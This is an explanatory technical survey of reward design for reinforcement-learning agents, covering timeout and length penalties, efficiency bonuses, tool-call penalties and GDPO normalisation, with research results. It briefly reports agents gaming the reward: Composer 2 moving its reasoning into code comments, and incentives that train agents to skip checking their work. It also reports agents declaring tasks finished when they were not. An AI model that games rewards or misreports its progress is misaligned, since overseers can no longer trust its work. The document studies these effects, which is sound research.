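*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines how this accumulates over many rollouts in a 3-billion-parameter model trained to solve maths problems with tools. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The tool-using model kept calling tools about as often as before, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

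The paper proves that, in a group with both right and wrong answers, the total push on tool calls is negative exactly when the wrong rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than the right ones. The proof applies to a version of GRPO that counts every turn when it calculates the average reward. Failed calls make the imbalance worse, because models tend to retry after an error and wrong rollouts contain more retries.

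The push can be stronger depending on how training averages over tokens. The original GRPO gives every rollout equal weight, but *DAPO* and many later methods give every token equal weight, so long rollouts count for more. Suppose a batch has two successes of 10,000 tokens each, with an advantage of +1, and two timeouts of 60,000 tokens each, with an advantage of −1. With equal weight per token, the timeouts have six times as much influence as the successes. In the paper's experiments, weighting by length turned the total push on tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

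These results come from small models, and the paper doesn't study timeouts separately. But timed-out rollouts are often the longest in a group and full of retries, so they are likely to have the same effect. A negative reward for timeouts would strengthen the effect whenever it increases the size of their advantages. Masking timed-out rollouts avoids the effect, and giving each rollout equal weight partly avoids it.

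The paper's solution keeps the failed rollouts but raises the advantage of every tool-call token in a group by the same amount, just enough to stop their average from being negative. Calls in successful rollouts still get a higher advantage than calls in failed ones. The method also compares rollouts that used tools with ones that answered directly, and trains on tool calls saved from earlier successes. Together, these changes raised average accuracy on six reasoning tests by 4.6 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter one.

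### Penalising habits instead of timeouts

A designer who mainly wants to prevent loops can penalise loops directly. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the reward then changes by 0.10 for each of these:

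| Behaviour | Change | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping after fewer than three tool calls | −0.10 | Unsuccessful rollouts only |
| Using up a turn's token limit without a tool call or a correct answer | −0.10 | Unsuccessful rollouts only |
| Repeating stock phrases that suggest the agent is stuck | −0.10 | Unsuccessful rollouts only |
| Repeating a search, or nearly repeating it | −0.10 | All rollouts |
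| Answering correctly without a forced instruction to use a tool | +0.10 | Fully correct rollouts only |

The scheme penalises quitting early as well as getting stuck, so an agent can't avoid a penalty by stopping immediately. A successful agent can take as many rounds as it needs, up to the limit of 75, and the scheme doesn't penalise reaching that limit.

The reward also can't fall below 0. Getting stuck lowers the reward for a 0.3 answer to 0.2, but an answer that scores 0 stays there. When four rollouts in a group are all completely wrong, they get the same reward, so training on them doesn't favour one way of failing over another. The drawback is that the penalties have no effect on the questions where the agent does worst, which may be where it loops most. Verma's correctness gate has much the same effect.

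Tai and colleagues also leave out standard-deviation normalisation, so a 0.10 difference between two rewards stays small. They weight each rollout equally in the update, whatever its length, which limits the influence of long failures. All of this makes the scheme much safer than a flat penalty for timeouts. But they didn't test training without the penalties, and the benefit for coding agents is unproven.

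In the main run, the agent's limit rose from 25 rounds to 50 and then to 75 over 25 training steps. A run with a limit of 75 from the start did no better early on and then got worse. The high limit may not have been the cause, because that run also kept learning from a stronger "teacher" model throughout, while the main run stopped using the teacher after five steps. Another run that kept the teacher for longer also declined, even with a limit of 25 rounds.

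### How much progress does a timeout hide?

Treating all timeouts alike makes sense only if they are roughly equally bad. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected relevant data in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* by giving 17 models 46 long tasks, such as reproducing a scientific result or repairing a data-processing system, with a 90-minute limit. A program scored each attempt from 0 to 1 according to how many parts of the task were complete, and a score of at least 0.95 counted as a success.

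Of 660 unsuccessful runs, 518, or 79%, ended because the time ran out while the agent was still working. In 19% the agent stopped by itself, and the remaining 3% were technical errors. (The success figures imply 732 unsuccessful runs, so this breakdown seems to leave some out.)

A 0-or-1 reward would score all 518 timeouts the same as an attempt that did nothing, but their average score ranged from 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model. Many had completed part of the work, but they were typically far from finished. They weren't clearly further along than the runs in which the agent stopped by itself, whose averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.51. The benchmark offers little support for treating a timeout as worse than a wrong submission, or as a near success that deserves protection. It only tested existing models, so it can't show which treatment leads to better learning.

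Other agents stopped too early. In 14 runs, the agent declared the task finished with a score of at least 0.75 but below the pass mark. Seven models did this on the same legal task, with about 20 minutes left. A timeout penalty would make this mistake more common, because it rewards agents for stopping rather than checking their work.

More time doesn't always help. DeepSWE's success rate rose by no more than two points when Together AI raised the context limit for testing from about 32,000 tokens to 128,000. Tai and colleagues' search agent scored 42.3% on a set of browsing questions with 75 rounds and 35.7% with 50. The 42.3% comes from a check during training and the 35.7% from the final test, so the extra rounds may not explain the whole gap. Developers can measure the value of extra time for their own agent by letting a sample of timed-out rollouts continue and counting how many succeed.

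A model can also learn to finish in time before reinforcement learning begins. In *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had to prepare a 1-billion-parameter model for a fixed stage of reinforcement learning. Some of the weakest results came from models that had learned to imitate long reasoning but not to complete it within about 16,000 tokens. The best result came from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which trained the model on complete reasoning examples and chose the version that finished more often within the limit. After reinforcement learning, that model averaged 31.9% accuracy, compared with 17.5% for a method designed by people. Opus 5.5 also chose different training data and taught the required answer formats, so finishing on time accounts for only part of the gap.

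*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018), which predates language-model agents, distinguishes time limits that are part of the task from those that aren't. If the limit is part of the task, as in a game with a clock, running out of time is a real failure, and the agent should be able to see how much time is left. Otherwise it can't tell whether it is in a promising situation with an hour to go or the same situation with a minute to go, when it can be hopeless.

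If the time limit exists only to keep training manageable, an agent that hits it would otherwise have continued and might have succeeded. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend adding an estimate of the future reward when the episode stops. For a coding agent with an outcome reward, this would be the estimated chance of success with more time, so a rollout with a 30% chance would count as 0.3 instead of 0.

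PPO can estimate the reward an unfinished attempt would have earned, using the model it trains to predict rewards. Standard GRPO has no such model, so its users have to choose between scoring the attempt 0, which assumes it would have failed, and masking it, which makes no assumption about the outcome. A score for partial progress could replace the estimate, but it would bring back the problems of partial credit.

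Time limits for most coding agents partly reflect users' concern about time and cost, but the exact limit in training usually depends on the available hardware. If the deployed agent will have a much larger time budget, there is less reason to score training timeouts as failures.

### Slow agents and overloaded servers

Pardo's distinction assumes that the agent used up the time, which may not be true when the limit is on clock time. An agent can waste 20 minutes by starting a program that never ends or opening an editor that waits for input. But a rollout can also run out of time because the server is busy, a container starts slowly or a network connection fails.

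DeepSWE's training ran 512 containers at once, and parallel experiments brought the total into the thousands. The load eventually crashed the software that managed them, a problem the team solved by moving the work to a larger cluster. The 20-minute limit covers delays from both the model and the environment, so a single rule masks both kinds of timeout. Masking is right for a server fault, which has nothing to do with the agent's choices, but it removes a useful lesson when the agent caused the delay.

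The tests that score the patch have a separate time limit. In training, DeepSWE gave a reward of 0 if they took longer than five minutes, while the official evaluation allows 30. A correct patch for a project with slow tests could count as a failure in training and a success in the evaluation. If the tests time out for every rollout in a group, all the rewards are 0 and the group is only wasted, but if they time out for some, training favours the patches that happened to be tested on faster machines.

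Faults do the most harm when the agent is good at a task. Suppose an agent succeeds on every rollout except the 2% that fail because of the server and get a reward of 0. About 15% of groups of eight will then contain at least one false failure. Without the fault, these groups would have had no effect on training. With one false failure, normalisation gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65 and the seven others +0.38 each, so the update strongly discourages a correct solution.

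A time limit also allows some agents more steps than others. Under the 90-minute limit in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, GLM 5.1 averaged 120 steps per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 321. Part of that difference comes from how long each model thinks, and part may come from how fast its provider generates text. Limits on steps or tokens depend much less on the hardware, but they don't stop a single command from running for hours, so most systems need a time limit as well.

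The training software can handle these cases separately if it records why each rollout ended. It can give each command its own time limit and return an error message when time runs out, so the agent can respond and continue. If the server fails, the software can repeat the attempt, or mask it if repeating it would take too much time or compute. A rollout that runs out of steps or tokens while the hardware is working can get the usual reward of 0 for failure.

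## Composer 2 and MiniMax M2: rewarding agents for finishing sooner

A timeout penalty affects only the rollouts that reach a limit. Developers who also want an agent to finish ordinary tasks sooner can add an efficiency bonus for using less time, fewer tokens or fewer tool calls, or a length penalty for using more. Cursor penalized its coding model Composer 2 based on how much work it did, while the Chinese company MiniMax rewarded its M2 models based on how long they took.

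### Composer 2: the first steps cost the most

Cursor wanted quick solutions to easy requests and longer thinking on hard ones. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives this length penalty:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted sum of the thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout. The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. The report doesn't give their values, the weights in x, or the size of the penalty compared with the reward for correct code.

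With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula becomes 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1). The first three units of effort add 2.0 to the penalty, but three more starting at x = 96 add only about 0.3. In general, the penalty grows at a rate of (1 + kx)^(−q) per unit of effort, which starts at 1 and falls as the rollout gets longer. An unnecessary search therefore adds much more to the penalty in a short fix than in one that takes hundreds of tool calls. Cursor reasons that users notice extra effort more on easy tasks.

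Agents still face pressure to finish long tasks sooner, because long rollouts have more to cut. The table shows how much an agent saves by shortening a rollout, with k = 1.

| Change in x | q = 0 (a straight line) | q = 0.5 | q close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 6 to 3 | 3 | 1.29 | 0.56 |
| From 99 to 96 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| From 99 to 49.5 | 49.5 | 5.79 | 0.68 |

At q = 0.5, halving a long rollout still reduces the penalty by over four times as much as halving a short one. As q approaches 1, the curve becomes a logarithm, and halving a rollout reduces the penalty by roughly the same amount regardless of its length.

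Cursor found that length penalties led the model to learn efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. This fits the formula, because an agent that opens three files in one turn instead of three makes the same number of calls but takes two fewer turns. The main text of the report doesn't compare this with a run without the penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the change the penalty caused.

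The weights in x also matter, because an agent can shift its effort to whatever is penalized least. During training, Composer 2 began to write long chains of thought in code comments and at times used only the terminal. Cursor responds to habits like these by adding further rewards. Perhaps thinking in comments was penalized less than ordinary thinking, and one terminal command replaced several tool calls, but Cursor doesn't give a cause.

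### MiniMax M2: a reward for clock time

In its report on the M2 models, MiniMax (2026) defines a speed reward:

r_speed = h(T_completion / T_baseline)

T_completion is the clock time the rollout took, T_baseline is a reference time, and h is a function that falls as T_completion / T_baseline rises. If each task has its own reference time, the effect of saving a given amount of time depends on the task's usual length. Saving two minutes lowers the ratio by 0.5 when the reference is four minutes, but by only 0.05 when it is 40. MiniMax doesn't specify h or explain how it chooses the reference.

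The speed reward is one of three components:

r = α × r_process + β × r_speed + r_perf

r_perf is the reward for doing the task well. r_process covers habits along the way, with penalties for malformed tool calls and for mixing languages. The weights α and β set how much the other two components count. An action's advantage is the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, minus a baseline. Since the completion time is known only at the end, every action in a fast rollout presumably gets the same credit for speed.

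As written, the formula rewards speed even if the agent fails, so giving up quickly can earn a higher reward than a slow attempt, as with timeout penalties. MiniMax may give the speed reward only for successes, but the formula doesn't include that condition.

MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), a post about the company's training system, explains why the company chose clock time. Two rollouts can solve the same task in very different amounts of time, depending on how long they wait for tools and sub-agents (helper agents that the main agent starts). MiniMax wanted to encourage agents to run these in parallel.

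MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model averaged 22.8 minutes per task on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 31.3 minutes for M2.1. The company calls this 37% faster, which is a 27% cut in time. Token use fell by only 5%, from 3.72 million to 3.52 million per task, so most of the saving must have come from something else. MiniMax's explanations for the model's speed include better parallel tool calling, better task decomposition and fast text generation. On search tasks, it reports about 20% fewer rounds. MiniMax doesn't compare models trained with and without the speed reward, so these figures can't isolate its effect.

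### Time, tokens or tool calls?

| Measure | What it encourages | What it leaves out | Sources of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Shorter reasoning and messages | Waiting for slow tools | Length of files and web pages, if tool output counts |
| Tool calls | Fewer searches, file reads and test runs | The difference between a quick search and an hour of tests | Little in the count itself, but agents can pack several commands into one call |
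| Clock time | Parallel calls and faster tools | Extra tokens used in parallel | Busy servers, slow websites and network delays |

Clock time is the measure closest to what a user experiences, and penalizing it pushes an agent to cut back on whatever is slow. *Timely Machine* (2026), a paper on time-aware agents, concludes that an agent on a fixed time budget should put more effort into each tool call when tools take most of the time, and shorten its reasoning when generating text takes most of it.

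But clock time is also the noisiest measure. *SPORK* (2026) found that tools took 37% of an agent's time on BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark. The median call took 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took around 70 seconds or more. If delays are independent, a rollout with 20 calls has a 64% chance of at least one such delay, so two rollouts that make identical choices can easily finish more than a minute apart. In *TVCACHE* (2026), waiting for tools took 7% to 43% of rollout time on average, depending on the benchmark, and over 90% in extreme cases. Counting the typical time for each tool instead of the measured time of each call would reduce this noise.

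Parallel calls can save tokens as well as time because the agent needs fewer turns, as *W&D* (2026) points out for research agents. But many calls depend on the result of the one before. *SPORK* reports that only 15% to 25% of calls could run in parallel with the previous one on SWE-bench and GAIA, a set of questions that require tools.

A penalty on generated tokens gives an agent little reason to make tool calls in parallel, because a call takes about as many tokens to write whether it is made in parallel or alone. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used such a penalty to train a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, and only 1.71% of the final agent's tool calls were parallel. The penalty may not be the cause, because the training tasks also changed between stages. After further training on rollouts with parallel calls, the agent's average number of steps fell from 53.5 to 36.6, but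 it scored 59.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.5% for the original agent.

### How a bonus of 0.01 can take over

Suppose all four rollouts in a group are correct, but two are slower and lose 0.01 reward. Standard-deviation normalisation makes this difference count as much as the difference between success and failure.

| Rewards | Advantages with normalisation | Advantages without normalisation |
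|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.005, +0.005, −0.005, −0.005 |
| 1.00, 0.99, 0, 0 | +1.01, +0.99, −1, −1 | +0.503, +0.493, −0.498, −0.498 |

Reducing the penalty to 0.001 wouldn't change the normalised advantages in the second row. *APR* (2026) shows that the penalty's weight cancels when every rollout in a group is correct, unless the penalty is small enough to be comparable to the constant added to the denominator. In the last row, where some rollouts fail, the same 0.01 penalty has little effect.

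The problem grows as the agent improves. With eight rollouts per task, all eight are correct in 43% of groups when the success rate is 90%, and in 66% when it is 95%. The rollouts in these groups would otherwise get equal rewards, but with an efficiency bonus the faster ones get more, so every such group trains the agent to be faster.

This can train an agent to stop checking its work even when checking raises the average reward. Suppose four of eight rollouts run the tests before submitting, which guarantees success but reduces the reward by 0.01, while the other four skip the tests and succeed 95% of the time. The average reward is 0.99 with checking and 0.95 without. But all eight rollouts succeed in 81% of groups, and normalisation then gives the rollouts that checked an advantage of −1 and the others +1. Averaged over all groups, checking gets an advantage of about −0.74, so training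 discourages it. Without normalisation, its average advantage is +0.02.

This is why Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* warns that doing so would hugely magnify small differences in behaviour when every rollout in a group is equally correct. MiniMax's advantage formula also omits the division.

Kim and colleagues keep the division but discard all-correct groups before applying the penalty. A successful rollout gets a reward of 1 if it uses at most N tokens, and 1 − α × ln(n/N) if it uses a larger number, n. The penalty then affects only groups that also contain failures, where it is small compared with the reward for success. But this gives the agent no incentive to be faster on tasks it always solves, which are the easy tasks that Cursor most wants to speed up.

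All-wrong groups have the same problem if the penalty applies to failures, as timeout penalties do. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) argues that the normalised advantages grow without limit as the answers become more similar in length. But in its example of two wrong answers, the gap between the rewards shrinks as fast as the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same size. Penalising only correct answers, as the paper proposes, still helps because every answer in an all-wrong group then gets the same reward.

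Even without normalisation, a large penalty can discourage correct work. If seven of eight rollouts succeed and one of the successes is slow, a penalty of more than about 0.14 puts its reward below the group's average. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that when nearly every answer is right, negative advantages may be unavoidable for some long correct answers. It suggests choosing a penalty small enough that a correct answer of average length doesn't get a negative advantage.

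Length penalties cause a different problem when success rates are low, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) attributes to failures with a reward of 0 lowering the group's average. Suppose one rollout in eight succeeds and its reward is reduced by 0.3 for length. Without normalisation, its advantage falls from 0.875 to 0.61, even though there was no shorter success to compare it with.

### How much accuracy does a stronger penalty cost?

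The most extensive comparison of length rewards comes from maths. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with several such rewards and tested it with limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The most aggressive reward, taken from the Kimi k1.5 model, compared lengths within each group of answers and also penalised long wrong ones. It worked best with the 2,000-token limit, but accuracy stagnated or collapsed with 32,000. Laser, a milder reward, gave correct answers a bonus for staying under 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy with the 32,000-token limit first fell and then recovered. Testing at only one limit, or too early in training, would have given misleading results.

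The difficulty of the training problems also affected the results. For these tests, Wu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to correct answers of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 to everything else. When they trained only on problems that the model solved at most half the time, its answers became far too short and its accuracy dropped sharply. In examples of these short answers, the model skipped its usual double-checking. Wu and colleagues blame the shortage of correct answers, which let the pressure to be short dominate training. Training on the easier problems was stable, and the model did about as well on hard test problems as it did after training on the full set.

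They then trained six larger or newer models on easier problems, with a generation limit at or near the target length. The table shows results on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Model | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.3% → 24.6% | 26.7% → 36.7% | 14,900 → 8,900 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% → 38.8% | 60.0% → 60.0% | 17,700 → 11,200 |
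| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45.4% → 46.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 9,100 → 4,800 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8% → 76.3% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 20,900 → 16,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% → 67.1% | 86.7% → 83.3% | 17,900 → 12,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 60.8% → 60.8% | 83.3% → 76.7% | 6,900 → 5,100 |

Average accuracy didn't fall for any model, while answers became 23% to 47% shorter. The models also got more training on maths, so the shorter answers may not have caused the gains. Three of the models each solved one or two fewer problems in eight attempts. This could mean that they had lost some variety in their approaches, but chance could also explain such a small drop.

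*Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford student project by Srinivasan, measured the trade-off for tool calls in a small simulation. The agent was a neural network with about 6,000 weights, not a language model. Without a tool, it could solve 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. The right tools raised all three rates to about 100%. Srinivasan varied the penalty for each call and trained three agents at each penalty level.

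| Penalty per call | Calls per easy task | Calls per medium task | Calls per hard task | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 98.2% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 97.5% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 97.3% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 92.5% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 72.7% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53.5% |

The agent mostly stopped using tools when the penalty for using them exceeded the benefit. On easy tasks, a tool adds about 0.1 to the chance of success, so a penalty of 0.10 makes it pointless. Some tasks need two calls, which explains the drop on medium tasks at a penalty of 0.30 per call, where two calls add only 0.50 to the chance of success but incur a penalty of 0.60.

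Srinivasan finds that a penalty of 0.10 is best, but the score used to judge this subtracts 0.1 per call from accuracy. Training with a penalty of 0.10 optimises almost exactly that score, so the choice of score nearly guarantees the result. The more useful finding is that accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points when the penalty rose from 0 to 0.20, but by another 24.6 when it rose from 0.20 to 0.50.

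### Agents that stop using tools

According to *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026), most experiments on agents' token use involve search or question answering, and few involve coding. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence for coding. They added their penalty in the third of five training stages because the agent's reasoning kept getting longer, which made training expensive. The penalty limited this growth. They report no noticeable loss in performance but don't give accuracy figures for the comparison.

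Search agents make many unnecessary tool calls, but rewarding them for making fewer can cause them to stop using tools almost entirely. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine 221 rollouts on GAIA, and it judged 68% of the tool calls removable. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter agent with OTC-PO, an earlier method that compares the number of calls in each rollout with the fewest in any correct rollout of the group. After step 300, the agent was making only 0.01 calls per rollout.

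A moving target like this can encourage the agent to stop using tools. If one rollout happens to guess the answer without a search, the target falls to zero, and every search in the other rollouts counts as waste. Once no rollout uses tools, the group contains no example of a helpful search. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can have the same result, because the agent stops exploring tools before it learns when they are useful.

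Cutting tool calls indiscriminately hurts accuracy most on hard tasks. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reduced tool use through instructions instead of training. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy fell by 17.3 points per call saved on easy tasks and by 42.4 points on hard ones.

### Paying for economy without losing accuracy

The simplest safeguard is to penalise effort only in successful rollouts, and to keep the penalty small enough that a success never scores below a failure. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gives correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, then subtracts 0.05 per tool call from the correct ones, for up to 16 calls. A correct answer therefore scores at least 0.2. Compared with an outcome reward alone, this cut tool use in tests from 5.1 turns to 1.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32-billion-parameter one, without reducing accuracy.

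However, the update has to include wrong answers. When Wu and colleagues masked all of them, the reward only distinguished short correct answers, which got 1, from long correct answers, which got 0. The model learned to give short answers and stopped reasoning. When they instead masked only the long correct answers, accuracy was higher than with the original reward, though answers were somewhat longer.

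Another safeguard is to set the allowance by task. *LightSearcher* (2025) does this much as *SAAS* does for search agents, but it sets the allowance to the fewest calls that have ever produced a correct answer to the same question, not just the fewest in the current group. One lucky guess made without any calls can therefore set the allowance to zero permanently.

Ye and colleagues avoid this by fixing a budget for each task before training. A language model reduces a known successful rollout to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget. The reward is then

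(value of the result) × (1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u)))

The value is 1 for a success and less than a third for a failure, depending on how much of the required evidence the agent found. The term u is the number of calls divided by the budget, with repeated calls counted twice, plus the share of evidence the agent missed. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so efficiency can change the reward by at most half, and every success scores higher than every failure. With γ = 1, an extra call near the budget lowers the reward by about 0.17 if the budget is three calls and by 0.05 if it is ten.

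They also add the known successful rollout to each group, so every group has an example of useful tool use. During training, they vary γ and the credit for evidence according to a "low" or "high" effort tag in the instructions, which lets users choose how much effort the trained agent makes. The table shows success rates and average calls on GAIA.

| Model size | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
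|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

The OTC-PO result for the largest model comes from before training collapsed. CARE-PO didn't collapse at any model size. Its ablations don't show which safeguard prevented collapse, because they used the 9-billion-parameter model, which didn't collapse under OTC-PO either.

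At low effort, over half of the 9-billion-parameter agent's reduction in calls came from rollouts that had previously run to the limit of 20 calls. Almost all of those had failed anyway, so shortening them reduced accuracy only slightly. But a language model labelled about a fifth of the eliminated calls as necessary. On four sets of shorter questions, where there were fewer unnecessary calls to remove, the agent lost accuracy at both effort levels. On one set, 2WikiMultihopQA, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 70.4% at high effort and to 63.2% at low effort.

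A penalty on the whole rollout is also an imprecise way to correct one wasteful habit. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that a single bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and checks how the hint changes the model's choice of words. It then trains the model to make similar choices on that turn without the hint. Because this training applies only to that turn, it doesn't discourage useful calls elsewhere in the rollout.

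## GDPO: keeping reward components apart in the update

Designers who add efficiency bonuses or format checks to a reward usually sum the components, and the training software compares rollouts by their totals. *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, argues that this discards information the agent could learn from. Its method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, compares rollouts on each component separately, then combines the results. The method has improved several training runs, including some with search agents, but it can also make a trivial component count as much as a correct answer.

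### What the sum loses

Suppose a rollout can earn 1 for correctness and 1 for format, and each group has two rollouts. In one group, the first rollout earns nothing and the second earns one of the two rewards, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the second rollout earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO subtracts each group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives advantages of about −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups. Being better on both counts therefore teaches the agent no more than being better on one. (The result is 0.71 instead of 1 because *GDPO* uses the version of the standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of rollouts. The calculations below do the same.)

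Without the division, the advantages are ±0.5 in one group and ±1 in the other. But removing it doesn't help when two rollouts have the same total. A correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both total 1, so they get the same advantage with or without the division. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that with continuous rewards, too, a rollout's advantage depends only on its total if the other rollouts in the group stay the same.

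*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that summing reward components can also magnify noise. If one of two rollouts earns 1 for correctness and the other earns 0.99 for something else, their totals differ by only 0.01, but GRPO turns that difference into advantages of ±0.71.

### How GDPO works

GDPO calculates advantages in three steps:

1. For each component, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation.
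2. Multiply each result by the weight of its component, and add them up for each rollout.
3. Subtract the average of these sums across the whole batch, and divide by their standard deviation plus a small constant.

In the group with totals of 0 and 1, the rollouts differ on only one component, which contributes −0.71 and +0.71, while the other contributes 0. In the group with totals of 0 and 2, both components contribute −0.71 and +0.71, so with equal weights the sums are −1.41 and +1.41. If the batch held only these two groups, the third step would shrink the advantages to ±0.55 and ±1.10. The second group's advantages would still be twice as large because the step divides both groups by the same number.

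The third step keeps advantages from growing as designers add components. When the Nvidia researchers left it out, some training runs failed to converge.

The table shows a larger group, with equal weights and before the batch step.

| Rollout | Correctness | Format | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
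| D | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO favours the correct answer here only because correctness is rarer than the right format in this group. If two answers were correct and only one had the right format, it would favour the well-formatted one.

GDPO still leaves some ties. *GDPO* gives the example of three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on one component and 0, 0, 1 on the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero, and *GDPO* states that its own method would produce non-zero advantages. With equal weights it wouldn't, because the normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel. Unequal weights would break the tie, but they would also break it in a plain sum.

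Before GDPO, *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescaled each reward component according to its variance so that all contributed equally, and tested this on machine translation and instruction following.

### Results on tool calls, maths and code

For tool calling, the Nvidia researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched the reference. The table shows results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, averaged over five training runs.

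| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The different scales of the two rewards may help explain the 0%. Without normalisation, a format difference of 1 is small beside correctness differences of up to 6. With normalisation, format differences produce a full-strength training signal in groups whose answers are equally correct. GDPO puts the two components on the same scale in every group, so part of its gain may come from giving format more weight. The researchers didn't compare GDPO with a plain sum that gave format a larger weight.

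The leaderboard also provides little evidence about long tasks, because accuracy on its multi-turn questions reached only 2.5% for the smaller model and 4.6% for the larger one, even with GDPO.

In the maths experiments, three models were trained for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. An answer earned a reward of 1 for being correct and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 and the share of answers that exceeded the token limit.

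| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% too long | 23.1%, 10.8% too long | 29.4%, 6.5% too long |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% too long | 50.2%, 2.1% too long | 53.1%, 0.2% too long |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% too long | 54.6%, 2.5% too long | 56.9%, 0.1% too long |

GDPO beat GRPO on AIME for all three models, but none of the models regained its original accuracy. Across the five maths tests, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong.

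For code, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 problems. With rewards for passing tests and for short, correct programs, GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than GRPO on four sets of problems, with about the same share of overlong answers. When they added a reward for programs that ran without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO had about three to four points fewer overlong answers and up to two points fewer programs with errors. The paper mentions repeated training runs only for tool calling, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences in maths and code.

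### Rewarding the easy component only after the hard one

In the maths runs, the models learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, and their accuracy fell as they did so. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, changing the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit.

The researchers therefore tried a conditioned reward, which grants an easy component's reward only if a harder component has reached a set threshold. The length reward became 1 for an answer that was correct and within 4,000 tokens, and 0 otherwise. This is a hard correctness gate, which Verma later argued against.

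To see why the condition matters, especially with GDPO, suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and one of the correct ones is too long. The table shows the advantages with equal weights, before the batch step.

| Answer | Plain sum | GDPO | Plain sum, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
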